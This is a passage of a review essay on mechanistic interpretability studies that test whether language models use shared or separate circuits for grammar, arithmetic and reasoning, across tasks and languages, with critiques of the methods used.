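*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence covers sounds, word forms, grammar and the meanings of words. Functional competence covers reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. For example, "The capital of France is Madrid" is a well-formed sentence, but it is a failure of functional competence because it gets a fact about the world wrong.

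The distinction comes from research on the brain. The language network responds only weakly to arithmetic or music. Studies of aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide causal evidence. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Varley and colleagues, in which patients who had lost much of their grammar could still do sums with a nested structure. Other patients with damage confined to the language areas largely keep their general reasoning and their theory of mind.

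However, some evidence suggests that language and arithmetic share some processing in people. Nakai and Okanoya reported in 2018 that the structure of a sum can affect how people process a sentence with a similar structure, and vice versa, an effect called syntactic priming.

In people, grammar and word meaning engage the same brain network, while reasoning engages others. If models are organised in the same way, circuits for formal tasks, such as grammar, should overlap heavily with each other and little with circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning. A model could match the brain in one of these respects but not the other.

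### A search method from neuroscience

Neuroscientists locate the language network by comparing brain activity while a person reads sentences and while they read made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same comparison to 18 language models. They used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. Their units are the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by

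t = (mₛ − mₙ) / √(vₛ/240 + vₙ/240)

where mₛ and vₛ are the mean and variance of a unit's activation on sentences, and mₙ and vₙ are the same for non-words. A unit ranks high if it is reliably more active on sentences.

In ten of the models, the researchers disabled the top 1% of units. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B then wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units disabled, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Disabling only 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the brain's language network does.

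The results for reasoning were mixed. The researchers compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units like those of the multiple demand network. Disabling these units should reduce performance most on difficult mathematics questions, but it clearly did so in only three of ten models. For theory of mind, the researchers compared ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map, and found specialised units in four of the ten models. These failures are not strong evidence that the other models lack such units, because the researchers tested only the top 1% of units and used one benchmark for each ability. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters.

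The positive result for language also does not show that language is separate from reasoning. A patient with aphasia can work on a written sum without understanding English. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand any question asked in words, so it fails at everything. A closer parallel to the patients would be a model with its language units disabled, tested on sums written only in digits.

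Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, object to the method. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model, whatever those units normally do. A control set of 1% of units chosen at random might include few of them. Ranking units by t partly guards against this problem, because a unit gets a high t only if its activation differs reliably between sentences and non-words. But a unit with very large activations and a small, reliable difference would still rank high. Disabling units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences would be a fairer control.

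### Ten tasks and two answers

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead. They make no claim about the brain, where some neuroscientists dispute the evidence for a separate language network and others reject the division between formal and functional language use. They chose five tasks of each kind:

- The formal tasks are subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming the category a word belongs to, and forming the singular or plural of an invented word ("one trult", "two trults").
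- The functional tasks are the Mary-and-John task, coloured objects, remembering which object is in which box, greater-than, and naming a country's capital.

The researchers studied five models with two to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each task, they used EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the smallest set of edges that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured overlap with the Jaccard index and transfer with cross-task faithfulness.

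| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Formal and functional circuits overlap little, as the brain evidence would predict. But formal circuits overlap with each other only slightly more than they do with functional ones, so there is no sign of a single set of edges for language. When the researchers clustered tasks by overlap, the tasks on agreement, on "never" and "ever", and on invented words formed a group, but the nearest task to that group was greater-than. The task of naming a word's category was grouped with the Mary-and-John, coloured-objects and boxes tasks.

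Differences in circuit size lower some of these figures. On average, the circuits range from 0.71% of the model's edges for agreement to 3.00% for coloured objects. Even if the larger of these two circuits contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only about 0.24. The researchers therefore also measured what proportion of each circuit the others contained, and again found no clear division.

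The functional tasks were written in English, which could have created some overlap with the formal ones. To check, Hanna and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on two more tasks without any English: completing bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for formal tasks, so reading English probably isn't the main reason for the overlap. The circuit for sums did not overlap especially strongly with the one for greater-than, although both tasks involve numbers.

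Every circuit contained all the MLP blocks in its model, and most of the edges common to all circuits ran between MLP blocks. Excluding this "MLP backbone" lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, which suggests that most of the overlap for a typical pair comes from elsewhere, although the researchers describe the backbone as the main source.

By contrast, when the researchers clustered the tasks by cross-task faithfulness, or which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed their own group. The separation was even clearer when they repeated the analysis with components or neurons instead of edges.

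### Why overlap and transfer disagree

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, while cross-task faithfulness depends mostly on the edges that most affect performance. For two circuits of 1,000 edges each, an overlap of 0.15 means 261 shared edges and an overlap of 0.11 means 198. Suppose the extra 63 edges between two grammar circuits include the ones that carry a noun's grammatical number to the end of the prompt. Each circuit could then do much of the other's task, although the index is only 0.04 higher. Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity for this reason.

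The separation is modest, though, because a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the full model's preference on another formal task (median 0.11). The clustering looks cleaner because it compares whole profiles. Two tasks have similar profiles if the same circuits succeed on both or fail on both, even if neither task's own circuit can perform the other. The formal tasks are therefore alike in which circuits support them, but one mechanism doesn't necessarily perform them all.

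Differences in accuracy between tasks may also contribute. The models scored at least 86% on every formal task, but only 55–79% on the Mary-and-John task. OLMo scored only 42% on the boxes task and 55% on coloured objects. A circuit may be less reliable if the model often gets the task wrong, and this mainly affects the functional group.

The boundary between the groups is also debatable. Knowing that a rose is a flower counts as formal because it concerns the meaning of a word, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France counts as functional. But in the same researchers' earlier study of GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming categories, a formal task, also worked fairly well for matching capitals to countries, a functional one.

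The results for neurons aren't directly comparable with those from the 46-task study. Hanna and colleagues count the entries of a component's output vector, a choice Arora and colleagues criticise, whereas Han and colleagues use the activations inside MLP blocks. Low overlap between output entries is weak evidence of whether the neurons inside the blocks are shared.

### Separating calculation from vocabulary

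A functional task usually combines several abilities. To answer "2 * 1 + 3", a model must read the symbols, follow the order of operations, calculate, and produce a number. Kisako and colleagues designed tasks that separate these steps and compared these tasks with language tasks in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-2B. Each task had 500 prompt pairs.

The main question is whether the circuit for sums written in digits works better on sums written in words, which need the same ability, or on spelling out expressions, which uses the same symbols. The table gives cross-task faithfulness scores in Qwen3-8B for circuits containing the top 2.5% of edges, before the researchers divide them by each task's score on its own circuit.

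| Circuit | Sum in digits | Sum in words | Spelling out | Parsing a sum | Parsing a sentence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sum in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing a sum | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
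| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums in digits and sums in words are almost interchangeable. The digits circuit scores 0.53 on sums in words, close to the 0.57 of that task's own circuit, and the words circuit matches the digits circuit on sums in digits. The digits circuit scores only 0.40 on spelling out, compared with 0.98 for that task's own circuit. This supports the researchers' view that circuits depend more on the ability a task requires than on its vocabulary.

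The reverse direction is less clear because the spelling circuit reaches 0.48 on sums in digits. Some of this score probably comes from the extra edges in a circuit of fixed size.

Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely separate. Their figures strongly support this in one direction, since in Qwen3-8B the circuits for sums are almost useless for agreement, choosing pronouns and naming categories. But the circuits for those three language tasks partly work on sums. On sums in digits, they average 42% of the score of the task's own circuit, compared with 27% on each other's tasks. In the other four models, too, the language circuits do about as well on sums as on each other's tasks, or better.

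The language tasks therefore can't be treated as a tight group with no connection to arithmetic. Almost any circuit of this size may be able to recover part of the preference for the right sum. Testing random sets of edges would show how much of the 42% is related to language.

### Parsing sums and parsing sentences

Arithmetic and language both have nested structure. In "6 + 2 * 5", the multiplication forms a unit inside the larger sum, much as "many students" forms a unit inside "many students study". A model with a general mechanism for finding such structure might use it for both. The evidence of priming in people makes this more plausible.

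Kisako and colleagues ask for the first term to calculate in an arithmetic expression. The answer is "2 * 5" for "6 + 2 * 5" and "6 * 2" for the paired prompt, "6 * 2 + 5". For sentences, they ask for the head word of the lowest constituent, which is the main word of the most deeply nested phrase. The answer is "students" for "many students study" but "study" for "students often study", because "often" belongs with the verb.

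The circuits for parsing sums and parsing sentences hardly transfer to each other's task. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for parsing sums scores 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for parsing sentences scores 0.18 on sums. Across the five models, the scores range from −0.04 to 0.26. In every model, the sentence-parsing circuit is worse at parsing sums than any of the other nine circuits, including those for agreement and pronouns. We would expect the opposite if the models used a shared parsing mechanism.

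However, the question about sentences is a strange test of grammar, because it requires knowledge *about* grammar, in terms that many fluent speakers never learned. The circuit for parsing sentences scores −0.03 on subject-verb agreement, so it doesn't seem to contain the grammar the model uses when it writes. It scores much higher, 0.47, on spelling out expressions, perhaps because both tasks involve finding an item in a short phrase and reproducing it in some form. The failure to transfer is evidence against a shared mechanism for answering explicit questions about structure, but a model might still use common parts when it reads a sentence or works out a sum.

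Parsing a sum also fails to group with arithmetic. The parsing circuit should be useful for sums, because someone who follows the usual order of operations has to identify the part to calculate first, such as "2 * 5". In Qwen3-8B, however, it scores 0.24 on sums in digits, the same as the circuit for subject-verb agreement. When the researchers cluster the tasks, parsing does not consistently join either the arithmetic or the language tasks.

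Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may calculate a sum by combining many heuristics, without parsing it first. Alternatively, a model may follow the order of operations but use different parts to report that order when asked, just as a person can apply a rule without being able to state it.

Scoring only the first token of the answer gives a circuit credit for favouring "2" over "6" in "6 + 2 * 5", even if it would not go on to complete the term. When the researchers scored the whole answer in Qwen3-8B, the circuits for agreement, pronouns and word categories did worse at parsing sums. Some of the apparent transfer from language to arithmetic parsing therefore came from scoring only the first token.

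### Does sharing predict accuracy?

De Varda and colleagues found that models with more overlap between the digit and word formats are better at sums in English words. The near-identical performance of the digits and words circuits seems to fit this finding, but the results of Kisako and colleagues show no such relationship. In the table, transfer is the digits circuit's score on sums in words divided by the words circuit's score on the same task.

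| Model | Accuracy in digits | Accuracy in words | Transfer from digits to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 85.2% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 77.2% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 60.0% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 45.4% | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6% | 41.2% | 1.16 |

Gemma has the highest transfer and the lowest accuracy. Its ratio is unreliable because its circuit for sums in words scores only 0.31 on that task, but the other four models have similar transfer despite large differences in accuracy.

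The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. De Varda and colleagues count shared neurons in 13 models, while Kisako and colleagues test how well a set of edges preserves the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the paired sum. A model can have that preference and still give a third, wrong answer. So high transfer between formats shows that the model uses similar connections for both, but not that it calculates correctly.

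A correlation across models also doesn't show that sharing circuits makes them more accurate, since better training could increase both sharing and accuracy. De Varda and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers within each model is more persuasive because it holds the model constant. But models might be more likely both to use the digits circuit and to answer correctly when the sums are easier. To test causation, researchers could strengthen the digits circuit on sums that a model gets wrong in words and measure whether its accuracy improves. Merullo and colleagues used a similar intervention to improve performance on the coloured-objects task.

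## Grammatical categories across constructions and languages

Most of the studies so far treat grammar as a single category to compare with arithmetic or reasoning. Linguists divide grammar into much finer categories that speakers rarely notice. Most people would call "Who did the man like?" a question and "It was the boy that the man liked" a statement. Linguists class both as filler-gap constructions because, in each, a phrase near the front (the filler) serves as the object of a later verb, leaving an empty place (the gap) after that verb. If a model uses the same parts to handle both sentences, their topic or vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason.

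Languages also mark the same category in different ways. Spanish has *hablo*, *hablas* and *habla* for "I speak", "you speak" and "he speaks". Swedish has *talar* for all three, and English changes only the last. Researchers can therefore keep the meaning constant and vary how much the verb form depends on the subject.

### Kinds of agreement

In agreement, one word takes a form that matches another. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters to see whether different kinds of agreement depend on the same units (numbers in the residual stream). They used BLiMP, which covers 67 phenomena in 12 categories and has 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. They adapted the search method of AlKhamissi and colleagues to find, for each phenomenon,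 the 1% of units that best separate its grammatical sentences from its ungrammatical ones.

These sets are stable. When the researchers searched two halves of a phenomenon's sentences separately, the two resulting sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units. The table shows how much the sets for different phenomena overlap in seven of the 12 categories. Random sets would share 1% of their units.

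| Category | Example | Shared within the category | Shared with other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | "these books", not "these book" | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | "the keys are", not "the keys is" | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement | "the girl saw herself", not "himself" | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Filler-gap | "I know who she met", not "I know that she met" | 13.2% | 5.2% |
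| Words like "ever" | "nobody has ever left", not "everybody has ever left" | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Irregular forms | "the broken vase", not "the broke vase" | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Quantifiers | "no one read more than two books", not "at least two" | 2.1% | 3.0% |

The top figure is high partly because some of the tests are nearly identical. Two of the determiner-noun phenomena differ only in whether the noun or the determiner changes, and they share 86% of their units. Overlap between different kinds of agreement is more informative. Subject-verb agreement shares 23% of its units with the other two kinds and 7% with phenomena outside agreement. For anaphor agreement, the figures are 15% and 6%.

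In English, the models seem to have a grouping broader than subject-verb agreement but much narrower than grammar as a whole. No unit in any model belongs to all 67 sets, which fits the low overlap that Hanna and colleagues found among formal language tasks.

Part of the overlap between kinds of agreement, though, could come from units that respond to any unexpected word. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, without breaking any grammatical rule. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13% with the agreement units. The researchers take this as a sign that agreement units mainly track grammar, since different kinds of agreement overlap somewhat more with each other. But 13% is close to the figure for anaphor agreement and higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar.

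The causal evidence is also limited. Disabling the units identified for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. The difference from random units was smaller with larger sets, where disabling 5% of units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, compared with 12.7 for random ones. More importantly, the researchers did not disable the units for one kind of agreement and test another. Their results show that the units overlap and that each set matters somewhat for its own phenomenon, but not that the shared units matter for both.

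The grouping is weaker in other languages. In the Gemma model, each kind of Russian agreement shares 22–26% of its units with the other kinds, but also 16–19% with phenomena outside agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say the pattern holds in Chinese too, but their figures support this only within certain kinds of agreement. The phenomena involving number in pronouns share 32% of their units with each other, while different kinds of agreement share less than 3%.

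One kind of agreement is between a noun and its classifier, a word that Chinese places between a numeral and a noun. The choice depends on properties such as the object's shape or whether it is alive. Linguists call this agreement, but it depends on meaning in a way that the agreement in "these books" does not. Noun-classifier agreement shares only 0.5% of its units with the other kinds, so the linguists' category here is broader than the set of cases the model handles with shared units.

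### Questions, relative clauses and clefts

Filler-gap constructions share far fewer units than agreement does, but a different method finds much more in common among them. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that carries the information that a filler has not yet reached its gap. They studied seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

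Take "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first can end there, so the model should predict a full stop. The second still needs an object, such as "him". The method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction **a** of length 1 so that changing the activation along it switches the prediction:

new activation = **b** + ((**s** − **b**) · **a**) **a**

where **b** is the activation on the sentence without a filler and **s** is the activation on the sentence with one. Everything at right angles to **a** stays the same.

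The researchers then applied the direction to other constructions. "It was clear that the man liked" needs an object, whereas "It was the boy that the man liked" doesn't. If a direction learned from other constructions makes the model end the first sentence with a full stop, the constructions share a signal.

Directions trained on all but one construction transferred to the one left out. In single-clause sentences, the effect was larger than on two controls at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "liked" and "ran", so the model had to choose between the same endings without any filler. Without this second control, a direction that merely promoted full stops would have passed the test.

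This is good evidence for a category that few speakers could name. But the signal is also narrower than the linguists' category in several respects:

- **Living and non-living fillers.** Transfer was stronger when both sentences had a living filler ("who") or both had a non-living one ("what"), even within one construction. The usual linguistic account gives this difference no role.
- **Clause boundaries.** A direction learned from "who the man liked" worked poorly in the middle of "who the nurse said that the man liked", although its effect recovered by the final verb.
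- **Particular constructions.** Embedded questions, such as "I know who the man liked", transferred well to others, and pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the man liked was…", received a lot. Relative clauses passed on little, and topicalisation ("Actually, the boy, the man liked") received little.

Boguraev and colleagues suggest that language models handle rare constructions with mechanisms from common ones that resemble them. In a sample of 16,622 sentences from the web, embedded questions occurred 308 times and pseudo-clefts six times. Relative clauses were the most common, at 504, but their influence was weak, contrary to the trend. The researchers attribute this to differences between relative clauses and the rarer constructions. That is plausible, but with only seven constructions, it is easy to find a difference that explains an exception.

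Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the test on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained on about as many words as a child has met by the age of 12. They measured how far the intervention moved the log odds towards the other prediction. A direction learned from questions scored 10.6 on other questions but 6.2 on topicalisation. A direction learned from topicalisation scored 9.8 on topicalisation and 7.8 on questions. Desai and Nair conclude that the model has something shared, but less general than the mechanism linguists propose. They acknowledge that punctuation could have contributed to the transfer, because the correct predictions were full stops and question marks.

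The 13% overlap in units is compatible with a shared direction, because a direction can spread over thousands of units and two constructions can share it even if different units stand out most in each. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also looked only at the last token of each sentence, whereas Boguraev and colleagues intervened from the filler onwards, where the model has to keep track of it.

BLiMP's categories may also be part of the explanation. BLiMP separates "islands", sentence types in which a gap sounds wrong, from filler-gap constructions. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) instead treats islands as cases where something blocks a general filler-gap mechanism. On that view, both categories involve the same mechanism, and low overlap between them would be weak evidence that the model has departed from linguistic theory.

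### The same task in English and Chinese

Comparing languages removes most of the shared vocabulary. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the Mary-and-John task in English and Chinese. They recorded how often each attention head made a large contribution. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English task and an unrelated English task about verb tense. Most of the heads also had the same roles in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other one.

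Two separately trained models, GPT-2 small for English and CPM-distilled for Chinese, use much the same steps. Separate models cannot share parts, so this is evidence of a common algorithm rather than a common circuit. The match isn't perfect, because GPT-2 has negative mover heads, while the Chinese model has a head that suppresses the repeated name in a different way.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as one circuit for one grammatical process. However, GPT-2 Medium uses many of the same heads for this task and for naming the colour of an object, so the circuit that English and Chinese share probably handles more than the grammar of indirect objects.

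Their second task does depend on grammar. In "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked", English changes the verb, but the Chinese version repeats it unchanged. Qwen2-0.5B relies on heads that copy the verb in both languages. Disabling three of them lowered the correct verb's rank by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Two other heads favour past-tense words and matter mainly in English, where they make the present-tense form less likely.

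The clearest difference between English and Chinese is in the late MLP blocks. Disabling them cut the model's accuracy at choosing between "walk" and "walked" from 97% to 47%, which is no better than guessing. In Chinese, the model still ranked the right verb first on about 25% of prompts. The model therefore seems to use the same parts in both languages to find the verb, and extra parts in English to inflect it. The Chinese result is less certain, because the model usually failed that task even with the blocks intact, and there were only 62 verbs.

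### Verbs that change and verbs that don't

Other studies find that models share grammatical information between languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that one attention head in Gemma 2B is mainly responsible for subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. It writes the subject's number along the same direction in both languages, and a few neurons in the last MLP blocks read it. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, report that features for number, gender and tense are often shared across many languages.

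Some pairs of languages share more units than others. For subject-verb agreement in the Gemma model, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a 72% overlap between Serbo-Croatian and Czech and none between Tamil and Breton. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units (rank correlation 0.46). *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 15 languages, with transfer centred on "hub" languages that resemble many of the others. But languages with similar grammar often have similar words too, so these correlations don't show that grammar is responsible.

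Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked at one difference, whether the verb changes with its subject. They tested 29 languages in six models from five families, using translations of the prompt "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He". For each attention head, they patched in its output from a prompt with the right pronoun and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right verb ending over the competing one. As on the faithfulness scale, a head scores 1 if it restores the whole preference by itself. This gave each language a map with one score per head, and the researchers correlated the maps, ignoring the signs of the scores.

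Among the 24 languages whose verbs change, the average correlation was 0.59. It was highest for switching from "I" to "you" (0.69) and lowest for switching from "they" to "we" (0.50). Individual language pairs varied widely around these averages.

This measure requires two different verb endings, so it can't include Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, whose verbs don't change. To include these languages, Gidi and colleagues measured how much patching raised the logit of the right verb. On this measure, languages with changing verbs resembled each other much more than they resembled the other four. English fell in between. In all six models, the English map was closer to the maps of languages with changing verbs when the contrast involved "he speaks" than when the English verb stayed the same.

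The comparison within English is the most interesting result, because the language and most of the vocabulary stay constant. All 29 languages have different pronouns for "I" and "he", so they all express the category of person. If circuits followed that category alone, the Swedish circuit would resemble the Spanish one, and the English circuit would resemble the Spanish one equally for every pronoun. The results suggest that sharing also depends on whether the grammar requires the model to use the category, in this case to choose a verb ending.

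However, the method would produce some of this pattern anyway. In Swedish, the right answer is *talar* with either pronoun, so patching has little to restore. The scores will be small and noisy, and noisy maps correlate poorly with other maps. Noise could also explain why the maps for the four languages with unchanging verbs don't resemble each other much, although three of those languages are closely related. English has the same problem except with "he". Comparing maps from two separate sets of Swedish prompts would show how much of the low similarity is due to noise.

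The researchers also report that heads important in two languages attend to similar things in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they describe attention with only three numbers: the shares going to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else, which usually gets most of it. Even the average profiles for languages with and without verbs that change form, which the researchers present as starkly different, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

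The prompts also resemble school conjugation exercises more than normal writing, and Kisako and colleagues' results suggest that a model may use different parts to answer explicit questions about grammar than it uses to write. The study leaves out MLP blocks, where Zhang and colleagues found the clearest difference between English and Chinese.

Swedish could help to separate grammatical number from the way a language marks it. Swedish verbs don't change with number, but adjectives do, so a car is *stor* ("big") and cars are *stora*. If the circuit for choosing between these adjectives resembled the Spanish circuit for singular and plural verbs, the model would be using a shared mechanism for number wherever a language marks it. If it resembled only the circuits for adjectives in other languages, the shared mechanism would be narrower than number and closer to a particular kind of agreement.

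## Grouping examples by mechanism instead of by task name

Almost every comparison so far groups prompts under a human task name, such as agreement or addition, and finds one circuit for the whole group. This assumes that the model handles all of those prompts in the same way. If it doesn't, the circuit mixes several mechanisms, and comparing it with another task's circuit reveals little about any of them.

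Rai and colleagues point out that the usual procedure never tests this assumption. The researcher scores each edge on every prompt by attribution, averages the scores over all the prompts, and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Suppose edge A scores 0.8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, and edge B does the reverse. Both average 0.4, so both enter the circuit ahead of an edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt. The circuit then works on all the prompts, although no prompt uses both A and B. Averaging can also remove a mechanism that only a few prompts use. If edge A scored 0.8 on only 5% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average would be 0.04 and the circuit would leave it out.

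### A circuit that mixes two tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed examples from two tasks, two-number addition and entity binding, to test whether a faithfulness score would expose such a mixture. A typical entity-binding prompt states which box holds the medicine and which holds the rose, then ends with "Box D contains the". The researchers used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

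| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits for addition and entity binding are useless for each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does each task at least as well as the separate circuit for that task. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The mixture circuit looks like two mechanisms side by side, which a researcher couldn't tell from its faithfulness scores alone.

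All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges. Since it does addition just as well, the model can apparently add without many of the rest of those edges. That leaves room in the mixed circuit for a second mechanism, and a stricter cut-off might have revealed the mixture.

The effect also appears in unequal mixtures. When the researchers combined the Mary-and-John task with repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, 30% names prompts were enough for the circuit to reach 88% of the score of a circuit found on names alone. But the effect depends on the method. With plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the circuit from the addition and entity-binding mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

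### Variants of one task

Prompts with the same task name may already rely on different mechanisms. This is more worrying than mixing addition with boxes, which nobody would do by accident. Rai and colleagues therefore tested 32 variants of four tasks. In the names task, for instance, they added a third person, switched to the passive, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the other variants that differed in the same respect.

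For variants i and j, they compared the two circuits on the same prompts:

shortfall(i→j) = faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

A transfer counted as failed if the shortfall exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. The table covers 136 pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
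| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. In one group of variants, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and only the position of the box in question changes. On questions about the eighth box, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's circuit for that position scores 0.93, while its circuit for the first position scores 0.27. On questions about the first box, however, the eighth-position circuit scores 1.22, higher than the first-position circuit's 0.80. (The paper's text gives this last score as 0.93, but the full results give 0.80.)

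A one-way result like this could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two distinct mechanisms share some parts. The full results also suggest that the last position differs from the others. The first-position circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on the second to seventh positions and drops sharply only at the eighth, and all three entity-binding pairs that fail in both directions involve the eighth position. The eight positions therefore seem more likely to use one or two mechanisms than eight separate ones.

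The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms within a task. Three of them involve the same change in three different models, replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y", which few people would call a different task.

Some of these failures are small, though. For one pair, the shortfall in one direction is 5.9 points against a noise level of 5.3. The noise level covers only the choice of test prompts, not how much the circuit would change if the researchers repeated the search. That change can be large, since circuits from two halves of the same variant have a Jaccard index of only 0.58. The index would have been a poor guide to transfer here as well. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

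### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Addition was one of the more uniform tasks in this test, but it appears less uniform at the level of individual neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the four basic operations in Llama3-8B and three other models. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule to some of the problems, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

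Their main example is "226 − 68 =", where the answer is 158. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, the two together would raise 158, 168 and 178 the most. A few more rules of this kind would give 158 the highest score, without any single neuron having to compute the answer. Other neurons respond to one of the two numbers in the problem, for example when the first is even, and often provide information that later layers use.

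For each operation, the researchers took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. They assigned a rule to a neuron if the problems the neuron helped most and the problems the rule covers overlapped by more than 60%. By this standard, 91% of the neurons follow at least one rule.

Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The model still solved most of the affected problems because several unrelated rules support each answer. Disabling neurons from all the rules that apply to a given problem made the model fail far more often than disabling the same number from rules that don't apply.

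The problems the model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons on average than the problems it got right, but those neurons contributed less to the right answer. The researchers had also expected the model to make mistakes when too few rules covered a problem, but this result didn't support that.

Rules as narrow as "results from 150 to 180" don't match any category that people use, and they fit Li and Subramani's finding that few neurons recur from one sum to the next. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, so the operations are also only partly alike.

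The apparent conflict with the variants of addition probably comes from the choice of units. Rai and colleagues counted edges between whole components, and two sums can share those edges even if they use different neurons.

### Different circuits, same performance

The opposite mistake is also possible: two circuits can look different even when the model does the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) by changing how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task fixed. Each prompt in their copying task contains five unrelated words and a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. A fifth condition uses words from all four bands.

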